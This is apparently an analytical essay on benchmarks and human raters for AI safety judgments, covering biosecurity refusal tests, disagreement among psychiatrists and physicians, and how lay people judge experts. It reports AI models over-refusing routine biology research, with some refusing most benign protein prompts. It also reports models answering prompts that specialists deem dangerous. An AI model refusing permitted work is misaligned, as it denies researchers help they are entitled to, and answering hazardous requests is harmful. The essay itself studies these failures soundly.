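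| Related Biology: harmless questions, some of them close to risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

The specialists varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not succeed by reacting to words like "dangerous". Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that deciding where risk becomes unacceptable still took subjective judgment. The consensus rule excluded requests on which the reviewers could not agree, so BioTIER probably leaves out the hardest cases, where a developer would most want the public's opinion.

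Models with extensive biological knowledge still answered some prompts that specialists considered dangerous. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and in one theme, which they leave unnamed for safety, most of the models answered every prompt they should have refused. The results do not show why. The prompts may look harmless to anyone who does not know how the information could be used, or the developers may have set a different threshold for refusal.

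*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules instead of case-by-case judgment to classify prompts as benign, borderline or dual-use. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set repeats one protein-design task with three different proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use version uses one that comes from a tightly regulated organism or that a public database tags as a toxin. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

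A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model can distinguish risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore use a score called Youden's J, which is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. The score is 1 if the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often.

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dual-use}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{benign})$$

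Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J, the difference between the two rates, was only 0.038. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, and its J of 0.787 was the best of the 19 models.

A lay rater with no training in biology could reproduce these labels by looking up each protein in the official lists and the database. But each label depends only on the protein, not on what the user wants to do with it. One of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is very close to the antivenom request. A model that refused both would gain marks from Weidener and colleagues for recognising danger but, when asked for a verdict, lose marks from Wintermute and colleagues for blocking routine research. A lay rater judging those refusals would be right by one standard and wrong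 by the other. Weidener and colleagues say that independent expert annotation is still needed to tell justified refusals from over-refusal among their borderline prompts.

### Why estimates of over-refusal differ so much

SecureBio's plain-language account of its own benchmark, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode for most general access models". LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, who helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, describing his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Each description fits the data its organisation collected.

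| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal | RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legitimate requests | Mostly short, conceptual questions | Research tasks with data files, often containing alarming words | Design tasks on ordinary human proteins |
| Refusals of those requests | About 2% or less for most of 52 models; 23.7% at the highest | 7% to 74% across 16 configurations | 0% to 91.5% across 19 models |
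| GPT-5.5's refusals | About 2% or less | 44% | 57.9% |

The range for BioTIER is lower partly because Marshall and colleagues included many older and more permissive models. But GPT-5.5's results also differed widely across the three tests, so differences in the requests must explain much of the gap. Most of BioTIER's harmless prompts are requests for an explanation. Those in the other two sets are requests to do a piece of work, which models refuse more often. On harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme.

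The benchmarks also set different standards for refusal. Some of the work that Wintermute and colleagues call routine would probably fall into BioTIER's middle set, where Marshall and colleagues expect a model to refuse members of the general public, so the same refusal would be an error in one benchmark and correct in the other. Even within BioTIER, the strictest models' over-refusals clustered around harmless questions close to dangerous topics.

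Over-refusal therefore seems rare when a curious student asks how something works and common when a biologist wants help with a job. A lay rater might judge the student's question reasonably well, because she could recognise a textbook topic or look it up. To judge the biologist's request, she would have to know what normal laboratory work looks like, so a developer who tested her only on questions like the student's would overestimate her ability.

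### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have had lay people and specialists judge the same dual-use requests to an AI system. The closest is *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* by Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025). They recruited 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Participants rated the dual-use risk of up to four real past projects from 1 to 5, after reading four to eight pages about each.

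The students gave higher risk ratings than the experienced reviewers, averaging 2.93 against 2.32. Much of the difference came from a project to produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug that is illegal in many countries, for mental health research. Students rated its risk at 3.50 and reviewers at 1.80. Greene and colleagues suggest that the groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. The mention of a drug may also have alarmed the students, much as the name of a toxin might alarm a lay rater, but the study did not test this.

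Students also recommended more precautions than the reviewers did, on average 3.61 of the eight on offer against 2.43, perhaps because the reviewers had a better idea of the cost and delay. The students were about as confident in their ratings as the reviewers were, so a developer could not use confidence to find the weaker judgments. The students rated each project before and after a long set of questions about possible harms and benefits, but they were given no new information, and their ratings hardly changed.

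The study is only weak evidence of what lay raters would do. The students had built organisms in a laboratory and knew far more biology than the public, and none of the projects concealed a hazard. The study also had no correct answers to score anyone against, because the reviewers' ratings varied as much as the students' did.

A paired test would fill the gap by putting one set of requests to lay people and specialists and scoring both against the same answers. Wording and substance should vary separately, so that the test can show which of them people respond to:

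| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | Antivenom research that names a toxin | An everyday laboratory question |
| **Hazardous** | An open request for help in causing harm | Standard advice on a protein whose file reveals a toxin |

All four kinds of request are necessary. Suppose a rater refuses every request with alarming words and accepts all others. If the test contained only antivenom research and hidden toxins, she would refuse every legitimate request and accept every hazardous one, so her J would be −1. With equal numbers of all four kinds, it would be 0. She might score above 0 in real use, because some malicious users openly say what they want. The researchers should therefore report results for each kind of request as well as the overall score.

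The researchers would also need to find out whether lay raters misjudge requests because they lack skill or because they lack information. Lay raters and specialists could each judge some requests from the text alone and others with a short, plain account of what the file contains and what people normally use it for. If the account brought lay raters' judgments close to the specialists', a developer could keep the lay raters and pay specialists to write the accounts. If lay raters still said the antivenom request should be refused after reading what the research was for, the alarming words would be swaying them even when they knew the facts.

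Other specialists should set the correct answers. Each should see all the information and reach a verdict alone before discussing it with the others. Requests on which they cannot agree have no correct answer, but the researchers could still use them to see whether lay people and specialists weigh the same risk differently. For that comparison, participants should say how likely and how serious misuse would be before they choose between refusing, answering everyone and answering only verified researchers. A lay panel that hears evidence and deliberates would need a separate arm of the study.

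The test would have to be fairly large. If a group caught 60% of the 46 concealed hazards in BioSecBench-Refusal, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 74%. With 200 such cases, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%. Security is a harder problem than size, because Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to their full set, and nobody should teach members of the public how a hazard works to test whether they can spot it. Lay participants would have to work from general descriptions written by specialists.

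### What a lay panel could still decide

Even perfect detection of hazards would not settle how much risk to accept, which Wintermute and colleagues regard as a matter of human values and governance. A lay panel could make that decision without reading protein sequences, provided that someone explained the choice in terms its members could understand.

The RefusalBench results show what such a choice might look like. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all of the dual-use prompts and 33.3% of the benign ones, while Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and 3.0%. A panel that picked the stricter policy would stop about 18 more of every 100 dual-use requests but also turn away about 30 more of every 100 harmless ones. Specialists would have to tell the panel how common each kind of request is, what harm the extra 18 could lead to and what research the 30 would have supported. They should also explain that many of the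 18 could be honest work, given how Weidener and colleagues assigned the labels. The panel could then state its preference, and the developer would have to turn it into a refusal threshold.

Some stricter policies don't involve a trade-off worth putting to the public. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, but refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%, and refusals of borderline ones rose only from 91.5% to 96.2%. By contrast, when Marshall and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on BioTIER in May and again in July 2026, its refusals of the prompts it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered almost all the harmless ones. A developer should look for improvements like Gemini's before asking the public how much research to give up.

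Existing polls don't answer the question either. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citizens in seven countries generally put safety before innovation in regulating AI, and tend to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies. These findings are useful evidence of which way people lean, but they don't show whether people would accept losing one vaccine project in ten, or one in three, for the sake of safety. Researchers could ask a panel that question.

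A panel could also consider who should get access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs to know this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. No rater, lay or expert, can tell the two apart from the text. The chikungunya proposal had the same problem.

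Wybitul would have developers check users instead. A user might need to prove her identity for moderately risky topics, at a cost of under $2, and hold a biosafety certificate for the riskiest ones. Honest users lose nothing if a developer asks for verification only where its model would otherwise refuse, because anyone who declines gets the same refusal as before. Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely does burden users, but Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

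Specialists can better judge whether these checks would stop a determined attacker. Marshall and colleagues, who also favour access for verified researchers, warn that people can share credentials and that proof of identity does not prove good intentions. But the checks also have drawbacks that a lay panel can weigh at least as well as a biologist can. They link people's names to the questions they ask, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. They could also shut out legitimate scientists in countries that do not issue the required certificates, and a panel drawn only from countries that issue them might overlook this.

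## Do experts agree well enough to set the standard?

Researchers usually score lay raters against specialists, such as the physicians who graded GPT-3's medical answers. This works only if the specialists mostly agree with one another. When specialists disagree, as the physicians did about involuntary psychiatric holds, whether a lay rater counts as wrong depends on which specialists the researchers hired.

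### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented users with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice answers. Each then scored every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

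The three psychiatrists agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement. For a single psychiatrist's scores, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure from 0.269 to 0.525. They disagreed slightly more on answers about suicide and hallucinations than on answers about ADHD. On average, scores were 0.60 points from the group's mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

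The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clear an answer was about the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while psychiatrist A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. According to interviews afterwards, they differed because C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

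The interviews also showed broader differences in what the psychiatrists prioritized. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could fail by making the person close the chat. C put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they were applying coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, not because their ratings were noisy.

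This is convincing for boundaries, where two people were plainly following different rules, but less certain for the other seven qualities. The psychiatrists explained their approaches after rating, and people can find a philosophy behind scores that were partly haphazard. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. Three raters, all trained in the United States, are also too few to show how common each framework is.

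Clinicians can agree about suicide risk under other conditions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated the safety of each chatbot conversation with a simulated user, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Their agreement might have been higher than that of Jafari's psychiatrists because they judged conversations rather than single replies, or because they used a different rubric.

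### How good answers produce low reliability

A low ICC does not always mean that raters disagreed much. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) tested an Android assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care offline. Clinicians scored 150 of its answers from 0 to 4. The average was 3.80, and 147 answers met the standard for acceptance, yet the ICC was 0.04 for safety and 0.07 for completeness.

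The ICC is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much the answers differ in quality, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ measures how much raters differ in strictness, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ measures the remaining case-by-case disagreement. When every answer is good, the numerator, $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$, shrinks towards zero, and so does the ICC, even if the raters disagree no more than before.

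The analysis that Okenla and colleagues published implies values of about 0.01 for the answers, 0.08 for the raters and 0.17 for the rest on safety, which gives 0.04. Suppose the same clinicians, with the same habits, had rated a more varied set of answers:

| Typical spread in the answers' safety (points on the 0–4 scale) | ICC |
|---|---|
| 0.1, as in the study | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 |

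The real figures would probably be lower, since clinicians may disagree more about mediocre answers than about good ones. But the calculation shows how much an ICC depends on the test set.

Okenla and colleagues also blame the low agreement on a strict reviewer, who averaged 3.50 on safety where the other two averaged 4.00 and 3.97. But removing the difference in strictness raises the ICC for safety only to about 0.06. On the completeness ratings, the strict reviewer averaged 2.63 and the others 3.97 each, and removing the difference raises the ICC from 0.07 to about 0.17.

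With an ICC of 0.04, almost all the differences between the safety scores come from the raters, so a developer could not use the scores to rank the answers. This does not show that clinicians cannot recognise a dangerous answer, because the reviewers saw hardly any. Only one answer was flagged for a critical error, by one reviewer out of three.

Simple percentages of agreement, by contrast, can overstate how well experts agree. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026) reports that three clinicians agreed 96% of the time on whether AI replies to people in distress were adequate. But nearly all the replies were good, with an average safety score of 4.98 out of 5. If each clinician had passed 98% of the replies at random, all three would still have agreed about 94% of the time. The paper also reports 100%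 majority agreement, but when three people choose between two options, at least two of them always agree.

A narrow range probably also explains some of the psychiatrists' low agreement figures. C averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, which leaves little variation to agree about. A narrow range cannot explain the low agreement on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13. C's harm scores are also hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues take them to mean that C saw more danger than the others did, but they describe the scales as running from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best. If that holds for harm, C thought the answers were very safe and was not severe on every scale.

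### How far physicians agreed on HealthBench

HealthBench offers a broader test, with many more physicians and more ordinary medical questions. A grader marks each of its criteria as met or not met. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. To check how well an AI model could do the grading, HealthBench collected 60,896 judgments on these criteria from 186 physicians, usually with two physicians per case.

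*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on whether the criterion was met in 22.5% of cases. They marked it as met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have split on about 35% of cases. Their agreement was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

HealthBench compared its AI grader with physicians using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader gains less from simply following the more common verdict (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1. The AI grader therefore matches physicians about as well as they match each other,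 which is a modest standard.

The check also covered only the consensus criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, 85% of the criteria were each specific to one conversation. The check did not test whether a second physician would endorse those criteria, and agreement on them could well be lower.

Unlike the psychiatrists, physicians on HealthBench did not fall into strict and lenient camps. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts comes from which physician was judging and 15.8% from which criterion was applied, while the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. One clear cause of disagreement was missing information or ambiguous wording in the question, where physicians split 28.0% of the time. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they split 13.4% of the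 time, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%).

This makes sense if physicians fill gaps in different ways. One of Jafari's psychiatrists described having to picture the person receiving an answer and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Developers can reduce this kind of disagreement by giving raters more details about the case, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists, shown the same borderline breast biopsy twice, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so the benchmark can't measure this inconsistency.

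The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The ten leading models did worst on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification, with a median pass rate of 66.1%. Physicians on the original HealthBench disagreed most often (30.0%) on the similar question of whether an answer should have sought more context. The models may ask too few questions, but they may also lose some marks for failing a standard that other physicians would not have set.

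### What the experts disagree about

If a user describes a sudden headache and a chatbot suggests resting at home, two physicians might disagree about whether that advice was acceptable. They could be disagreeing about the facts, how much risk to accept, or what a chatbot is for.

| Disagreement about | One physician thinks | The other thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | About 1 in 100 such headaches is a dangerous bleed | About 1 in 5,000 is |
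| Acceptable risk | A 1 in 1,000 chance justifies a trip to hospital | A 1 in 1,000 chance does not |
| The AI's role | A chatbot cannot examine anyone, so it should always refer | It should give its best judgment, as a nurse on a telephone line would |

As with lay scores, a single verdict hides which disagreement it is, unless researchers also ask each physician how likely harm is.

Experts often agree fairly well on facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct. Pairs of them agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts had an ICC of 0.940 on diagnosis and 0.748 on how to take the medicine. Those figures are for the five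 experts' average rating. The equivalents for a single expert are about 0.76 and 0.37, and only these are comparable with the single-rater figures for the psychiatrists.

Subject matter alone does not predict how often experts agree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring the same answers agreed 95% of the time on a set of patient-management cases but only 67% of the time on a set of landmark diagnostic cases, although diagnosis sounds like the more factual task.

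Experts who apply the same test to the same answers can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians used the same materials and written criterion to judge whether 50 AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty. One passed 52% of the answers and the other 70%. They may also have read the criterion differently, which a study of this size cannot rule out.

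The dispute over boundaries is the clearest disagreement about the AI's role. A and C could have agreed on every fact about a user's condition and still disagreed about whether a chatbot must keep saying it is not a professional. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that raters' views on whether AI belongs in mental health care probably affected their scores.

An outside public could not legitimately settle the factual disputes, since how often a headache is caused by a bleed does not depend on a vote. It has a good claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because its members are harmed by both missed emergencies and unnecessary nights in hospital, but it would need experts to tell it the odds. Its claim is strongest on the AI's role, because clinical training does not teach anyone what a company's chatbot ought to be. That question is still partly factual. Jafari and colleagues point out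 that strict disclaimers may reduce over-reliance but drive away people who have no other support, and only research can show how large each effect is.

### Why defer to experts anyway?

Experts who disagree with each other still catch errors that lay raters miss. Two psychiatrists may disagree about disclaimers, but either would probably notice a dangerous drug combination that an untrained reader would overlook. Lay readers accepted most of the GPT-3 answers that physicians had scored low. A developer who discarded expert labels because the experts' agreement (ICC) was poor would have to rely on raters who do worse on the questions that have a right answer.

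Random disagreement is also easy to reduce by averaging. If the psychiatrists' disagreements were all noise, the average of nine psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.77, compared with 0.27 for one. Experts may also know more about risk, since they have seen what happens to patients after a bad decision. But good prose can sway them too. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

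The case against deferring to experts is strongest on questions of values. Experts are an unrepresentative sample of the people who will use the chatbot, and nobody chose them for their views on liberty, risk or the place of AI. Adding more experts does not help. If the psychiatrists differ on principle, averaging the judgments of nine gives a more precise measure of the mix of philosophies the developer happened to hire. The sample is also narrow geographically. Of the tasks in *InclusionMed* whose country could be identified, 94% came from the United States.

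Experts often disagree even about which values a decision involves. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians mark whether each option in the study's 50 dilemmas promoted, violated or left untouched values such as the patient's autonomy. Pairs of physicians gave the same answer 59% of the time. In 17% of comparisons, one said the option promoted a value and the other said it violated that value.

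Procedures that produce a single expert answer tend to hide disagreement. When A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither would defend. BioTIER kept only the prompts on which all its specialists agreed. Other teams have one more physician break the tie, which leaves the dissenting vote out of the answer key. Longer discussion can bring raters closer together, but Jafari and colleagues warn that the result may be conformity to the group. Bokov and colleagues cite related work on groups of AI agents, where pressure to agree can silence a correct minority. They also note that when two physicians disagree about a real patient, it is not always possible to tell who was more accurate.

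Developers should not keep every dissent. If one physician of ten misremembers a dose, that is a mistake, not a difference in clinical philosophy. Jafari and colleagues suggest calculating agreement separately for each quality, averaging the ratings where agreement is adequate, and otherwise keeping the individual ratings, labelled with each expert's stated framework. They would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for more caution or human review when the system is in use. This seems sensible, though a low ICC alone should not trigger caution or review, because a batch of uniformly good answers would also produce one.

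### When is a lay panel wrong?

Before a researcher says that a lay panel got a case wrong, she needs to know how often experts disagree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a procedure she could borrow, though it was used to check an AI grader. Three senior physicians independently judged 159 answers. The researchers then scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. The AI grader passed if its score was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error included their average.

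A lay panel could face the same test, with two changes. The margin-of-error rule makes passing easier when the sample is small, so the panel should judge enough cases to give a narrow margin. The researchers should also count each kind of mistake separately. Two physicians might disagree on 20 answers in 100, all on minor matters. A panel might also disagree with the physicians on 20 answers, but because it passed 20 dangerous ones, which would make it unsafe to rely on despite the identical agreement rate.

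When researchers compare scores rather than verdicts, disagreement among the experts limits how closely any panel can correlate with them. If that disagreement is random, even a perfect panel's correlation with the experts' average cannot exceed the square root of that average's reliability. The three psychiatrists' boundaries scores had a reliability of 0.223, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.47. A panel that reached 0.40 would look poor but would be close to that maximum. The same kind of limit applies to the emotional-support study's comparison of lay people with its two trained raters.

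If the experts disagree on principle, the panel has no single true score to match, so the researcher should compare it with each expert separately. A panel that matched A on boundaries and contradicted C would have taken a side in a professional dispute, and a researcher who called it wrong would only be expressing a preference for C's rule.

It is therefore safest to say a panel was wrong when the question is factual, the experts judged it independently with the same information, and nearly all of them gave the same answer. These conditions are met when a panel approves a harmful dose, but not when it wants fewer disclaimers than a psychiatrist does. Many published comparisons cannot show whether a panel was right or wrong because, as Jafari and colleagues note, the major papers on training with human feedback rarely report how well their raters agreed.

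## Can a non-expert tell which of two experts is right?

A lay panel that hears two specialists contradict each other has to decide which to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave this problem its standard form, called it the novice/2-experts problem in *Experts* (2001). Unlike a scientist, who can test a colleague's claims against what she already knows, a novice has no opinions about the subject, or none she trusts enough to use, so she needs another reason to prefer one expert.

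The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she can still have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's case is better than the other's. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

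### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice cannot check most of an expert's premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion, but she can sometimes follow how a debate goes. Suppose two toxicologists disagree about whether a solvent causes cancer. The second points out a problem with every study the first cites, while the first has no answer to the studies the second cites. The novice doesn't know whether the objections are sound, but Goldman thinks she may still take this pattern as inconclusive evidence that the second toxicologist knows more.

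Goldman put much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since a well-coached witness can look better informed than she is. He credited the legal scholar Scott Brewer (1998) with a sharper version of this doubt. Brewer warned that manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in courts where each side hires its own witnesses. When confidence can be bought, it is much less useful as evidence that an expert knows the subject.

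Agreement from other experts seems more solid, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ mean that the first and second experts believe it. The weight of their joint opinion is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose each expert believes 80% of true claims in the field and 20% of false ones. If one expert endorses a claim, that favours it by four to one, so a novice who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. If a second expert reaches the same view independently, the ratio rises to 16 to one and her confidence to 94%. But if the second expert just repeats the first, he would agree whether the claim was true or false, so her confidence should stay at 80%, even if a thousand others did the same. A small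 group of independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group that takes its views from one leader, though a novice often won't know which kind of group she is looking at.

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because a university that awards a degree vouches that the holder has mastered the methods and facts its own experts consider basic. Credentials can therefore reflect mistakes that a whole field shares. A novice would find it very hard to detect a bias that most of a profession shares.

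An individual expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored studies. The gap may not be entirely due to bias, since companies may also sponsor drugs they expect to do well. But a novice who knows nothing else about two conflicting reports has a reason to prefer the independent one.

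Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them because some answers that once required expertise become easy to check with time. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. On the day itself, anyone there will be able to look up and see. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can tell, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something. Track records are less useful for claims that time does not settle so plainly, such as whether a suicidal user would have been safer with a different reply.

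### Anderson's more hopeful answer

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that ordinary people with a secondary education and a web browser can judge which scientists to trust. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) sets out checks on whether a scientist is expert, honest and willing to answer critics, and on whether the trustworthy scientists agree.

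Anderson ranked expertise from the general public, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the field in question, with trust rising steeply for those who publish research in that field. Conflicts of interest and misleading statistics count against a scientist's honesty. To judge whether scientists answer their critics, a layperson can look at the form of a debate. In Anderson's example, a person who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats the claim. A layperson can see that this is not a reply, even without knowing whether the palaeontologist is right.

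Anderson tried the checks on climate change, using only Wikipedia and the first results of a web search. This quickly turned up a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and a petition against the scientific consensus with a claimed 31,072 signatures. Only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a PhD in a climate-related subject, and *Scientific American* found one active researcher in a sample of 30 of these.

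Climate change is a favourable case for non-experts because thousands of scientists have studied it and national academies have published their conclusions. Where experts have not reached a consensus, Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgment. A panel that followed this advice could not choose between the psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot disclaimers, and raters cannot suspend judgment on a form that requires a score.

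Anderson also distinguished the ability to judge experts from the inclination to judge them well. She described an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photograph and strong academic credentials of a supposed climate author. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communal values considered him a trustworthy expert, against 23% of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When he called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86% respectively. His credentials were equally strong in both versions, so people judged him partly by whether they liked his conclusion. Lay raters may do the same in cases that involve values, where they often have a view before they read any evidence.

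### When jurors hear an expert from each side

Jurors often face Goldman's problem. The American judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between experts when the experts were called because the jurors didn't know the subject. Researchers mostly study this with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial in which the researchers can decide which expert's science is sound.

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors tell good research from poor. Community members acting as jurors read a trial summary in which a defence expert described either good or poor research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version criticised the research methods. Hans (2025) reports in the review *Juries Judging Science* that the opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence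 expert's research was good. Jurors who read the opposing testimony gave more guilty verdicts, whether or not it addressed the methods.

Scepticism of this kind can look like better judgment if a researcher counts only the flawed testimony that jurors reject. Suppose that jurors accept 90% of sound testimony and 80% of flawed testimony when they hear one expert, and that hearing an opposing expert lowers these rates to 70% and 60%. The jurors now reject twice as much flawed testimony, 40% instead of 20%. But they also reject three times as much sound testimony, 30% instead of 10%, and the gap between the two acceptance rates is still only ten percentage points.

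Hans describes other experiments in which an opposing expert had more effect. In one, Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates had less effect. In another experiment, a witness who explained research on the limits of firearms examination weakened the prosecution's evidence. These results show that a second expert can reduce the first's influence, but not that jurors can tell when the second expert is right, because a witness who undermined sound evidence would also count as effective.

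Kovera's own overview, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, mentions one opposing expert who did help jurors judge quality. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, the expert used a visual demonstration to go through the flaws in the other side's study and explain how each one undermined its conclusion. Jurors could then follow the criticism step by step for themselves.

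### Which flaws jurors notice

A scientific study can have flaws that don't show in its conclusion. It may lack a control group, a comparison group that did not receive the treatment. It may have a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Or the researchers may have let their expectations influence their measurements. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested whether jury-eligible adults notice these flaws in psychological research.

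Later accounts of this research agree that jurors missed the confounds and the researchers' expectations, but differ over control groups. The Association for Psychological Science overview lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise. In a 2019 article, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera wrote that mock jurors were sensitive to missing control groups. The second account fits better with a national survey that Hans cites, in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

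Chorn and Kovera then tested whether a well-informed cross-examination would help jurors evaluate a psychological test, in a study that Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises. A psychologist testified about intelligence tests she had given to children. The researchers varied the reliability of the test and whether the psychologist knew in advance which children the school expected to do badly. Under this cross-examination, the psychologist said how reliable the test was and, in the version where she had known what the school expected, admitted that her expectations could have made the results invalid. The 192 mock jurors were no better at evaluating the test after hearing this.

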